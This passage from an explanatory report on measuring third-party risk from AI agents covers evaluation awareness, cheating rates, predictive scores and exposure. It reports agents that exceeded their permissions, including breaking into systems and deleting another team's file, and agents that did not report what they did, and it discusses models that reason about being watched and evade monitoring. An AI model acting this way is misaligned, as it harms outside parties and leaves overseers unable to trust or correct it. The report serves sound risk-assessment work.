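All these methods estimate how an agent behaves under test conditions, and models are very good at distinguishing tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real users, it classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for replayed conversations. The best argument for replaying conversations is that this rate is close to the one for real conversations.

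A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one. But the models also reasoned about who was checking their work in 62% to 76% of runs in alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. How much this matters depends on how that reasoning affects what they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 99% of tests and 5% of real runs to be tests, and that it oversteps in 2% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of the others. It will overstep in 0.02% of test runs and 1.9% of real ones, so the test understates the real rate by a factor of 95. A test can also overstate the rate, because an agent that believes every target in a hacking test is fictional may attack more freely than it would in real life. The behaviour of Google's Gemini agents suggests this, since they stopped when they found that their targets were real.

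*CheatBench* showed that cheating rates depend on the kind of task. They also depend on its difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A purchasing agent that passes a test with three cooperative printers may therefore behave worse when all three refuse.

Differences between models are very large even when the tasks stay the same. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, most of them as listed in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

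| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of this cheating would harm other people in a shared environment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space that several teams used. The agent deleted a large file that another team still needed and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan has some claim to independence because it says it pays for its public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers (Gray Swan, 2026).

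An operator choosing a model would be foolish to ignore a difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. But neither figure is the rate at which the model would cheat at the bakery. Every scenario gives the agent a chance to cheat, while many real tasks don't, so the rates resemble the conditional casualties of a rocket launch:

cheating per task = chance that a task offers an opportunity × chance that the agent takes it

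Gray Swan measures roughly how often an agent cheats when it has the chance, for its own 25 kinds of opportunity. A deployed agent may have many such chances. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's view that agents meet them many times a day, and that the target rate should therefore be very close to zero. An agent that met 50 chances a day and took 0.8% of them would cheat about once every two and a half days.

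The last factor also depends on which opportunities a tester includes. If Claude Opus 5.5's 120 clean runs on Ozer and Nti's programming tasks were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its rate for such tasks at 2.5%, below the 4.1% that Gray Swan found. The difference in tasks probably explains at least part of the gap.

An operator also can't assume that the next version of a model will behave like the last. The two Gemini models in the table differ by a factor of almost eight. The UK's AISI found no relation between how capable models were and how often they cheated, according to CyberScoop, and its researchers suspect that training methods explain the differences. So a newer model may cheat more or less often than the one before it, and an operator can't tell which from its higher scores on capability tests.

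### Predicting failures from motive, capability and evasion

If nobody can test every situation, it might help to measure a few underlying traits that predict behaviour in many of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, attempt this for loss of control in the society-wide sense. They give each model a score between 0 and 1 for misaligned motive (M), for the capability to do harm (C) and for the evasion of monitoring (E), using 29 sets of test tasks. They then multiply the three:

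score = M × C × E

The product is high only if a model has the motive, the capability and a tendency to evade monitoring. A model that lacks only the last would score low, on the assumption that somebody would catch it.

To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in closed environments. In one group of cases, an agent short of memory could shut down another agent's program to make room for its own. A case counted as a failure only if the agent reached the harmful goal and a second AI model that checked the record afterwards did not detect this. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84.

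This relationship is strong, but it is based on only 13 models. If they were independent draws from a larger population of models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is greater because five of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The models are also no longer the latest. The one from OpenAI, for example, is GPT-5.2.

The correlation falls to 0.57 when Huang and colleagues try to predict how often a particular model fails in a particular scenario. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is about 71% for the averages but only 32% for the individual scenarios. The lower figure is the relevant one for the bakery because an operator usually cares about one model and one kind of work.

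Neither figure gives a probability of failure in deployment, because the correlations would have been the same if every failure rate in the study had been a thousand times lower. The cases were also far from ordinary office work. In one that Huang and colleagues print, the agent has standing instructions to hide a copy of a malicious program before deleting the original. Failures in such a case partly measure how readily a model follows harmful instructions, which an ordinary business such as a bakery is unlikely to give.

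The score can still help assessors decide which models to examine more closely and developers decide what to fix. Huang and colleagues retrained one Qwen model on the motives it had scored badly on, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Retraining it on all five motives they measure reduced failures by the same amount but made the model worse at general tasks.

### What old logs settle when an agent changes

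An operator that already runs an agent has logs of its real work, which avoid many of the problems with tests. The difficulty is that they describe the agent as it was. In AGENT-RISK, Zhao and colleagues work out how much of a changed agent's risk an operator can read from the old logs. They go through each logged run and look for the first point at which the change would have made a difference. This divides the risk into three parts:

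harm after the change = harm in runs that would go exactly as before + harm in runs that the change would stop + harm in runs that would continue differently

The old log is enough to answer the first part, provided that nothing else about the agent or its surroundings changes. For the second part, the operator must also decide how to value a stopped run, for example as a failed task with no further harm. The last part requires new runs, or at least similar cases in the log. Without either, the operator can only work out the best and worst possible outcomes.

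In a toy example, an agent takes four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A proposed rule would end the run at any action that scores above 0.94, so it would stop this run at the third action. Suppose the log records only that the run did harm. The rule would have prevented the harm if it came with the fourth action, but not if it came with the second. The log would be identical in both cases, so the operator couldn't distinguish them even after collecting thousands more such runs.

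Zhao and colleagues measured how much this missing detail matters in a sandbox, a closed computer on which an agent worked through typed commands. Harm meant breaking one of the sandbox's rules. From 300 logged runs that recorded harm at each step, they could show with 95% confidence that a stopping rule would keep the rate of harmful runs to at most 6.4%. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could show was 15.9%. The one-row-per-step log that Bouke proposes for the bakery would need only one more column to record any harm done at each step.

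Suppose the new rule refuses the third action but lets the agent try something else. The old logs don't record what the agent would do next, because the action wasn't refused in those runs. Zhao and colleagues had logs of 7,200 runs and wanted to decide whether to approve two rules of this kind. To be approved, a rule had to keep harm to 25% or less and preserve enough successful runs. They restored saved copies of the sandbox from just before each refusal and let the agent continue from there.

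| Share of runs with harm | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range from the log alone | 24.4%–34.5% | 10.0%–45.1% |
| Estimate with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Measured when the rule was live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with reruns and live | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests and needed about half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that could reach both. Treating every refusal as the end of the run would wrongly put the first rule just under the limit, at 24.45%, because it ignores the harm that the agent does on its next try.

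These results come from one family of fairly small open models, and from harm rates of 16% or more. The rule of three still applies to reruns, so even 7,200 clean runs would leave an upper bound of about 0.04% on the harm rate. The bakery would also struggle to restore its starting point, because it can save a copy of its agent's files but can't return a printer to the moment before an email arrived. It would have to simulate the printer's replies.

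The method also assumes that the agent has no advance information about the change. When Zhao and colleagues announced a rule in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on tasks more often than they had predicted from the old logs. Logged results may also not apply at all to a new model. Given the same inputs and random settings, the old model reproduced every logged run, while a new model reproduced none of 99. If the bakery's software vendor changes the model, the bakery can still take tasks for new runs from the old logs, but it can't reuse the logged results.

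## Who is exposed when an agent can reach anyone online at any hour?

An operator that knows how often its agent will cause an out-of-scope effect still has to work out how many people each effect could reach. Drone operators get this number from the population density under the flight path. The bakery's purchasing agent has no comparable area in which to count people, because it can email a print shop in Porto as easily as one across the street, at any hour.

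For an agent, the equivalent of population density is the set of people and systems it can reach. The equivalent of flight hours is the number of steps it takes or out-of-scope attempts it makes. Hours are a poor unit for agents because one may send three emails in an hour and another three thousand.

### A precedent from cyber risk

Security analysts already had this problem with hackers, who can attack from anywhere. One response is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe as the most mature attempt to bring insurance-style calculation to cyber risk. Its main factors are threat event frequency, which is how often somebody tries to attack, vulnerability, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and loss magnitude, which is what a successful attack costs:

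expected loss per year = threat event frequency × vulnerability × loss magnitude

If the bakery receives 200 fraudulent invoices a year, pays one in 100 of them, and loses €3,000 each time, its expected loss is €6,000 a year. An analyst using FAIR would give a range for each factor, such as 100 to 400 invoices, a 0.5% to 2% chance of paying, and €1,000 to €9,000 per payment. The yearly loss could then be between €500 and €72,000. To find out how likely the extremes are, the analyst has a computer draw a value from each range, multiply the three values, and repeat this thousands of times. This procedure, a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a curve of possible losses much like the one Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

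None of this requires a location, and the first two factors apply fairly well to agents. Frequency is the number of steps multiplied by the attempt probability, a, and vulnerability is the boundary yield, b.

Jackson and colleagues point out that FAIR and similar methods assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. An agent's characteristics can change overnight if its vendor replaces the model. The methods also can't trace how a new capability makes a new kind of attack possible, and some FAIR-style models treat the factors as independent. In the invoice example, a fraudster who writes more convincing invoices might also ask for more money, so very large losses would be more common than in the simulation.

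A more basic problem for third parties is that a company normally uses FAIR to estimate its own losses from an attack by outsiders. When the purchasing agent oversteps, the threat comes from inside the company and someone outside bears the loss. The bakery would count the printer's unpaid boxes only if the printer sued or the bakery chose to pay. An assessor who cares about the printer therefore has to count third parties' losses separately.

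### Counting the parties in reach

An assessor could sort third parties into three tiers, according to what would have to happen before an out-of-scope effect reached them. These tiers are an illustration, not an established standard.

For example, the firm that maintains the bakery's online shop runs a coding agent that has permission to edit the websites of 20 client businesses. These clients are in the first tier, the parties the agent can reach through permissions it already has.

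The firm's servers also hold the data of 2,000 other businesses, behind a password that the agent doesn't have. These businesses are in the second tier because a single failure, such as a colleague leaving the password in a shared file, would let the agent reach their data.

Finally, the firm publishes a free payment form that web developers build into their own shops, and a million people type their card numbers into it. These shoppers are in the third tier, the people who depend on something the agent can alter.

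Exposure is the sum, over all these parties, of the chance that the effect reaches them once there is one:

exposure = Σ P(effect reaches party i | an out-of-scope effect occurs)

| Tier | Parties | Chance of reaching each | Expected number reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted permissions | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| One failure away | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Dependent on something the agent can alter | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |
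| Total | | | 40 |

If 1% of the agent's runs have an out-of-scope effect, the average run reaches 0.4 third parties.

Suppose the firm then discovers that the agent can publish a new version of the payment form without review, and raises the probability in the third row from 0.00001 to 0.001. That row's exposure rises from 10 to 1,000, and total exposure rises from 40 to 1,030.

The total can thus depend almost entirely on the number with the least evidence behind it. By the rule of three, the firm would need to see about 300,000 out-of-scope effects, none touching the payment form, to be 95% confident that the chance of one touching it is at most 0.00001. The firm should switch the agent off long before then, so it is more practical to find out who can publish a new version of the form and who checks it first.

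A tampered payment form could reach everyone who uses it. In that case, the 10 in the third row represents a one in 100,000 chance of reaching a million people at once. Ten separate losses would give the same total, but losses from a shared cause are a different problem, so an assessor should report the third tier on its own as well as in the total.

There are real cases of all three kinds. The agent that publicly attacked the matplotlib maintainer apparently needed only its ordinary ability to post online. The exposed access key that an OpenAI agent used to look up earnings figures is the kind of failure that lets an agent reach the second tier. In AISI's July test, only a maintainer's refusal kept an agent's malicious code from reaching the users of an open-source project.

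The third kind may be getting more likely. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What operators let their agents do

To fill in the first tier, an assessor needs to know what permissions agents have in practice. The best public data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message) that customers' agents made through the company's programming interface. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call.

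By this count, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human was involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

These figures reflect a particular mix of work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version of a file. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The purchasing agent spends much of its day emailing suppliers, so its share of irreversible actions would be many times higher than 0.8%.

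Even if only 0.8% of its calls were irreversible actions, an agent that made 100 calls per run would average 0.8 irreversible actions per run. Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls from the same run, so the study can't show how these actions cluster. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the actions were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest were tests.

The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when there was none. Involvement was lower on harder tasks, at 67% of calls for the most complex goals against 87% for the simplest. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve several hundred steps one by one.

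People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

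That works well for code but badly for email, since interrupting the agent a second after it presses "send" is too late for the recipient. Anthropic argues that requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is probably right, but its own figures suggest a less burdensome rule. If only one action in 125 is irreversible, a person could approve just those, provided that the software recognises them beforehand.

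A second study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), collected 177,436 public tools that agents could use. The tools are built on the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, distinguishes action tools, which change something outside the agent, from tools that only read or analyse. A general-purpose tool gives access to an open environment such as the web, while a narrow one might work only with one company's ordering system.

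| | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Public tools available | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Packages of tools that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

The second row matters most for exposure. If the purchasing agent can use only the ordering systems of twelve suppliers, the bakery can list everyone in the first tier. Once the agent has a web browser, that tier includes anyone with a contact form, so the bakery can no longer list everyone in it. Stein also found that packages that let agents act as well as read made up 94% of general-purpose package downloads.

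Stein calls the set of actions an agent can take in the world its "action space". This is a reasonable but loose stand-in for reach, because a tool that edits a file on the user's own laptop counts as an action tool but exposes nobody else. Downloads are also a loose measure of use, because they count installations, leave out tools that run on a remote server, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The trend towards action is therefore more credible than the exact shares.

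Neither study shows how many steps agents take in total, which would be the equivalent of flight hours. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026 and reported that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But hours of use don't show how many people are exposed, because an agent could spend them fixing its user's own code, which exposes hardly anyone, or writing to a great many strangers. A survey of practitioners that Stein cites is closer to what an assessor needs. It found that 68% limited how long their agents ran unattended, typically allowing at most ten steps before a human stepped in.

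### How far the operator's control extends

The three deployment features that Bengio and colleagues single out correspond roughly to the three tiers. Permissions determine who is in the first tier. Access largely determines who would be exposed after a single failure. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, while a customer service chatbot could not. Criticality relates to how many people depend on the systems the agent touches.

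An operator can reduce all three, but Bengio and colleagues warn that competition gives operators reasons not to. Limiting access and permissions costs money and takes time. The bakery could give its agent the whole mailbox in a minute, whereas creating a separate mailbox for supplier emails and moving the correspondence there might take a day. An assessor should therefore check what the agent can reach today, since the original design document may describe stricter limits than the operator put in place.

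Beyond a certain point, the operator can't reduce exposure by itself. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments by how much common governance binds the agents that interact:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The bakery might have one agent that buys supplies and another that pays invoices, and it can shut down both.
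- Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. If the bakery's agent negotiates with printers' agents on a trading platform, the bakery can withdraw its own agent but depends on the platform to deal with the others.
- In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. If a stranger's agent copies a price list that the bakery's agent posted by mistake, the bakery may not even know whom to ask to delete it.

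Reid and colleagues mainly claim that with each step towards the open internet, more of the necessary controls lie outside the deploying organisation. The framework contains no probabilities, so it can't supply the numbers for the three-tier measure, but it does help determine who could lower them. The bakery can lower the first number in the table by itself, while an estimate for an open environment has to include failures that nobody at the bakery could stop.

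Their report focuses on agents that deal with other agents, but the same limit applies when the other party is a person. The bakery can cancel its agent's password, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent to a printer.

Reach also depends on how capable the model is. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration error gave the models a better start than AISI intended.

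For the shop-software firm, this means the 0.01 in its second row applies only to one particular model. An agent that can break in on its own is more likely to reach those 2,000 businesses than one that needs somebody to leave a password exposed. Exposure can therefore rise if the vendor installs a stronger model, even when permissions stay the same. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the AISI result, though it cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

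### Exposure lasts until someone notices

A crash exposes people for a few seconds. An agent's out-of-scope effect can go on exposing them for months, for instance if it leaves a private folder open to the public. Let q be the chance that a given person comes to harm on any one day while the folder is open. If the days are independent, then:

chance of being reached within t days = 1 − (1 − q)^t

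With 2,000 people in the folder and q = 0.001, the expected number of people reached is 2 if somebody closes the folder after one day and about 161 if it stays open for 84 days.

It took about 84 days for anyone at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, to read that an OpenAI agent had broken into its statistics portal. Information Age reconstructed the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November 2026.

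| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to check whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

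Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the first access to 18 June, so its count of days until the email is one day longer.

Different people could have shortened each part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

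The agency also added some delay. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which attracts hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. The email sat there for almost 36 hours.

The long exposure apparently did not cause great harm in this case, but the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it during those weeks, and the agency couldn't fix a flaw it hadn't heard about. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the whole exposure, because the flaw existed before the agent found it, but the 29 days after the company had documented the breach are harder to excuse.

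The breach happened between four and five in the morning. The portal was as exposed then as at noon, and there were probably fewer people around to notice. A drone that crashed into an office district at that hour, by contrast, would probably hit nobody.

Other delays are less well documented. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice its agent's intrusion for a week. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* says that OpenAI's monitoring missed its agents' takeover of the German wiki and that two independent researchers found two months of activity. But according to Fortune, unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about it for weeks before the press reported it. Their knowledge would have done little to help the people who run or use the wiki unless someone told them.

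The average of these delays will be too low because the list includes only incidents that somebody found. It leaves out effects that nobody has noticed yet, whose delays are still growing.

Publication can be slower still. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", although the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Waiting is reasonable because announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it invites attacks. That reason doesn't apply to a private message to the owner, which an operator can send on the day it finds the problem.

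The bakery could cheaply shorten its own delay by having someone read the agent's sent emails every evening. If the agent had sent a confidential price list to eight suppliers at noon, most of the damage would already be done by then. But an unapproved order for 20,000 boxes might still be waiting at the printer's, and the manager could cancel it before the press started in the morning.

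## How is the severity of harm measured when its upper limit is unknown?

A falling drone can kill only the people beneath it, and it does little further harm once it lands. An agent can cause people to lose money, private data, a service they rely on, trust in what they read, or even their lives. The harm can also keep growing after the operator has switched the agent off. If the bakery's purchasing agent emails 20,000 invoices to the whole address book, the manager can shut it down within a minute, but fraudsters may still be using the customers' details a year later. The assessor's estimate of €20 per leaked invoice was a guess about a harm with no obvious upper limit.

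### From deviation to extinction

Stix and colleagues tried to put such harms on a common scale in their 2025 *Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of society-wide loss of control, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for a cost estimate. They rate each scenario on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop both the AI system and the damage it has already started. With the leaked invoices, stopping the system takes a minute, but stopping the damage may be impossible.

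The Playbook distinguishes three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. OpenAI's Operator agent, for example, once made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as with human extinction.

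A deviation can be a loss of control in the agent sense, but Stix and colleagues reserve the term for the two higher degrees. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage. To get this figure, they adjusted for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event. The assessment's threshold for earthquakes and floods was only $100 million.

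Eight of the 12 scenarios count as bounded and four as strict, and none as a deviation. To plot them, Stix and colleagues convert dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The table applies this formula to five of their scenarios, with the bakery's unwanted boxes for comparison.

| Event | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unwanted order of cake boxes | $4,000 | 24 | Deviation |
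| An AI system steals from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes many people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI-directed weapons draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| An engineered virus kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

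The biggest problem with this scale is that it uses the same dollar figure to set both severity and persistence, so all 12 points lie on one straight line. A one-day blackout and a permanent leak of medical records would share the same point if they cost the same. Stix and colleagues concede that the two measures are not always equivalent, but think they are close enough for these scenarios.

The dollar figures also depend heavily on assumptions. For the virus, Stix and colleagues value a life at $50,000, following an earlier author. At $1 million a life, the same deaths would cost more than four times their figure for extinction. Their estimate for the email assistant counts only one year of medical bills for anxious American adults and leaves out any cost of the distrust itself. The Playbook also gives the smallest estimate as $3 billion in one place and $30 billion in another.

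No scenario falls below the line, which mostly reflects what researchers choose to write about. The line is of little use to an operator, because an event in which almost 350,000 printers each lost $4,000 would still count as a deviation.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, keeps the two measures separate. He first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, then assigns one of three severity classes. A loss of control can therefore be classed as permanent even if it kills nobody. However, he describes the severity classes mainly by the response they call for, such as shutting down part of a network or a country's power supply, so they don't measure the harm either.

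### Comparing unlike harms

Converting every harm into money lets an assessor add up different kinds of harm, but the total omits any harm that nobody has priced. It also doesn't show how much a loss matters to whoever bears it. Losing €4,000 might close a small print shop but would hardly affect a supermarket chain.

Severity bands rate harm without putting an explicit price on it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, during which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The scale had five bands, from negligible to catastrophic, each defined separately for ten kinds of harm. The table gives the top three bands for two of these kinds. The last column divides the smallest financial loss in each band by the smallest number of casualties, treating every casualty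 as a death.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Implied price of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | $1 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |

The bands implicitly put a price on a death, and that price is a tenth as high at the top of the scale as it is lower down. They also give one casualty the same rating as 99. As printed, they assign no level to a loss of $50 billion.

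Saeri and colleagues admit that the harms they define as one severity level may not be equally severe. They class both a permanent authoritarian regime and a million deaths as catastrophic, but suggest that the regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. This affects their main result, that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks across that 10% line.

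The remaining option is to keep the scales separate, as Kaplan and Garrick did with people and radiation doses. The bakery could list money lost, customers whose data leaked and days without deliveries. But separate scales rank two options only when one is at least as good as the other on every scale. If a new email filter prevents leaks but delays orders, the manager has to decide how many days of delay to accept to prevent a leak. Separate scales are still the fairest choice when third parties bear the harm, because the printers and customers can see the trade-off and object to it.

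### Whether anyone can undo it

Two harms of the same size can differ in whether anyone can reverse them. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, make this a factor of its own. They estimate an insurer's losses from logs of what agents did, and score each action roughly as follows:

action risk = irreversibility × (reach + uncertainty + timing + attribution)

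Each item in the brackets has a weight. Attribution is how clearly the loss can be traced to the action. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, an action with an irreversibility of zero gets a risk score of zero, however many systems it affects. When Xu and colleagues removed irreversibility, the rank correlation in their test fell from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than when they removed reach or uncertainty. This is partly because the formula already gives irreversibility more influence than the other factors.

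Xu and colleagues' approach suits insurers better than third parties. It assumes that an action that only reads data can't cause a loss that anyone could claim for. But when an agent reads a customer's medical file, the customer loses some privacy even if the agent changes nothing, and nobody can make the operator forget what the agent found.

Whether a harm can be reversed, and at what cost, also depends on how soon someone acts. In an invented example, a manager can cancel an order of cake boxes for free until printing starts, at half price until delivery, and not at all afterwards. Recording the severity only as "€4,000" leaves out these deadlines and costs. It would be more useful to record who can reverse each kind of harm, until when and at what cost, because the operator could then work out how quickly it has to notice the harm.

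### When past losses say little about the average

Once an assessor has chosen a unit, they can measure severity by averaging past losses if the harms are of roughly similar size. This method fails for heavy-tailed losses, where a few enormous events make up most of the total.

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe with two numbers. The smallest loss is θ, and the tail index α determines how quickly larger losses become rare:

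P(loss > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ

mean loss = θ × α/(α − 1), if α > 1

If α is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite. The table shows how strongly the results depend on α, with losses given as multiples of the smallest loss.

| α | Mean loss | Loss that one event in 100 exceeds | Share of all losses due to the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66 | 66% |
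| 1 | Infinite | 100 | – |
| 0.7 | Infinite | 720 | – |

At α = 1, losses above a given size become ten times rarer each time that size grows tenfold. Losses between €10,000 and €100,000 therefore add as much to the mean as those between €1,000 and €10,000, and so does every larger tenfold range. Because there is no largest range, the mean is infinite.

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of €1,000 and a tail exponent α of 1.1, so the true mean is €11,000. An assessor with 50 past losses has about a 60% chance of having seen none of the worst 1%. A record without them averages around €3,800, so the assessor would probably underestimate the mean by a factor of about three. If α is 1 or below, more data doesn't help, because the average keeps rising as larger losses arrive.

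Chen and Wang accept that real losses are finite, since there is only so much money in the world, but they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that imposing a limit can give misleading results. With a smallest loss of €1,000 and α = 0.7, the mean loss is about €24,000 with a cap of €1 million, €208,000 with a cap of €1 billion, and €1.7 million with a cap of €1 trillion. The estimated severity therefore depends mostly on the cap, and nobody knows what the cap should be for AI agents.

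Whether agent losses have such a tail is an open question. Xu and colleagues note that agents have no history of settled insurance claims. The closest evidence, from cyber risk, is conflicting. Studies cited by Chen and Wang put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), however, finds a value clearly above 1 in its own database, which implies a finite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be certain that real data come from an infinite-mean model.

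The Pareto formula also fits only the largest losses. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) reports that real distributions follow it strictly only above a threshold that may be very high. It would poorly describe the bakery's everyday mistakes with paper napkins.

Heavy tails can also undermine insurance, which relies on sharing losses. Suppose ten firms with independent losses agree to split each loss equally. A loss must then be ten times as large to hurt a firm as much as before. At α = 1.5, losses that large are about 32 times rarer, so sharing protects the firms even though each is now exposed to ten sources of loss. At α = 0.7, they are only about five times rarer, so sharing doubles each firm's chance of a ruinous loss. Trout and colleagues warn that agent insurance could end up in this position, where each new policy adds more exposure to catastrophe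 than premium to cover it.

### Curves and worst cases

An assessor who can't trust the average loss can still report how often losses of each size occur, using a frequency–severity curve much like the one Kaplan and Garrick proposed. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) builds one for cyber events that hit several organisations at once. It uses an AI model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The claims did not show the full economic loss, so the paper uses the number of victims as a stand-in for it.

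They found that events ten times as large were about 5.5 times rarer, which corresponds to an α of 0.74. They then extrapolated from the largest event in their data, the 2023 MOVEit mass data theft, which they valued at $2 billion. The last column shows the loss divided by the return period.

| Loss of at least | Average return period | Loss per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion |
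| $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion |
| $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion |
| $500 billion | 474 years | $1.1 billion |
| $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion |

The values in the last column increase from top to bottom, so the rarest events contribute most to the expected loss. Their estimates are also the least certain. The 206-year figure has a standard deviation of 621 years, and two other distributions fit the data about as well but imply that huge losses are much rarer. Henderson and colleagues chose the heavier-tailed distribution because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

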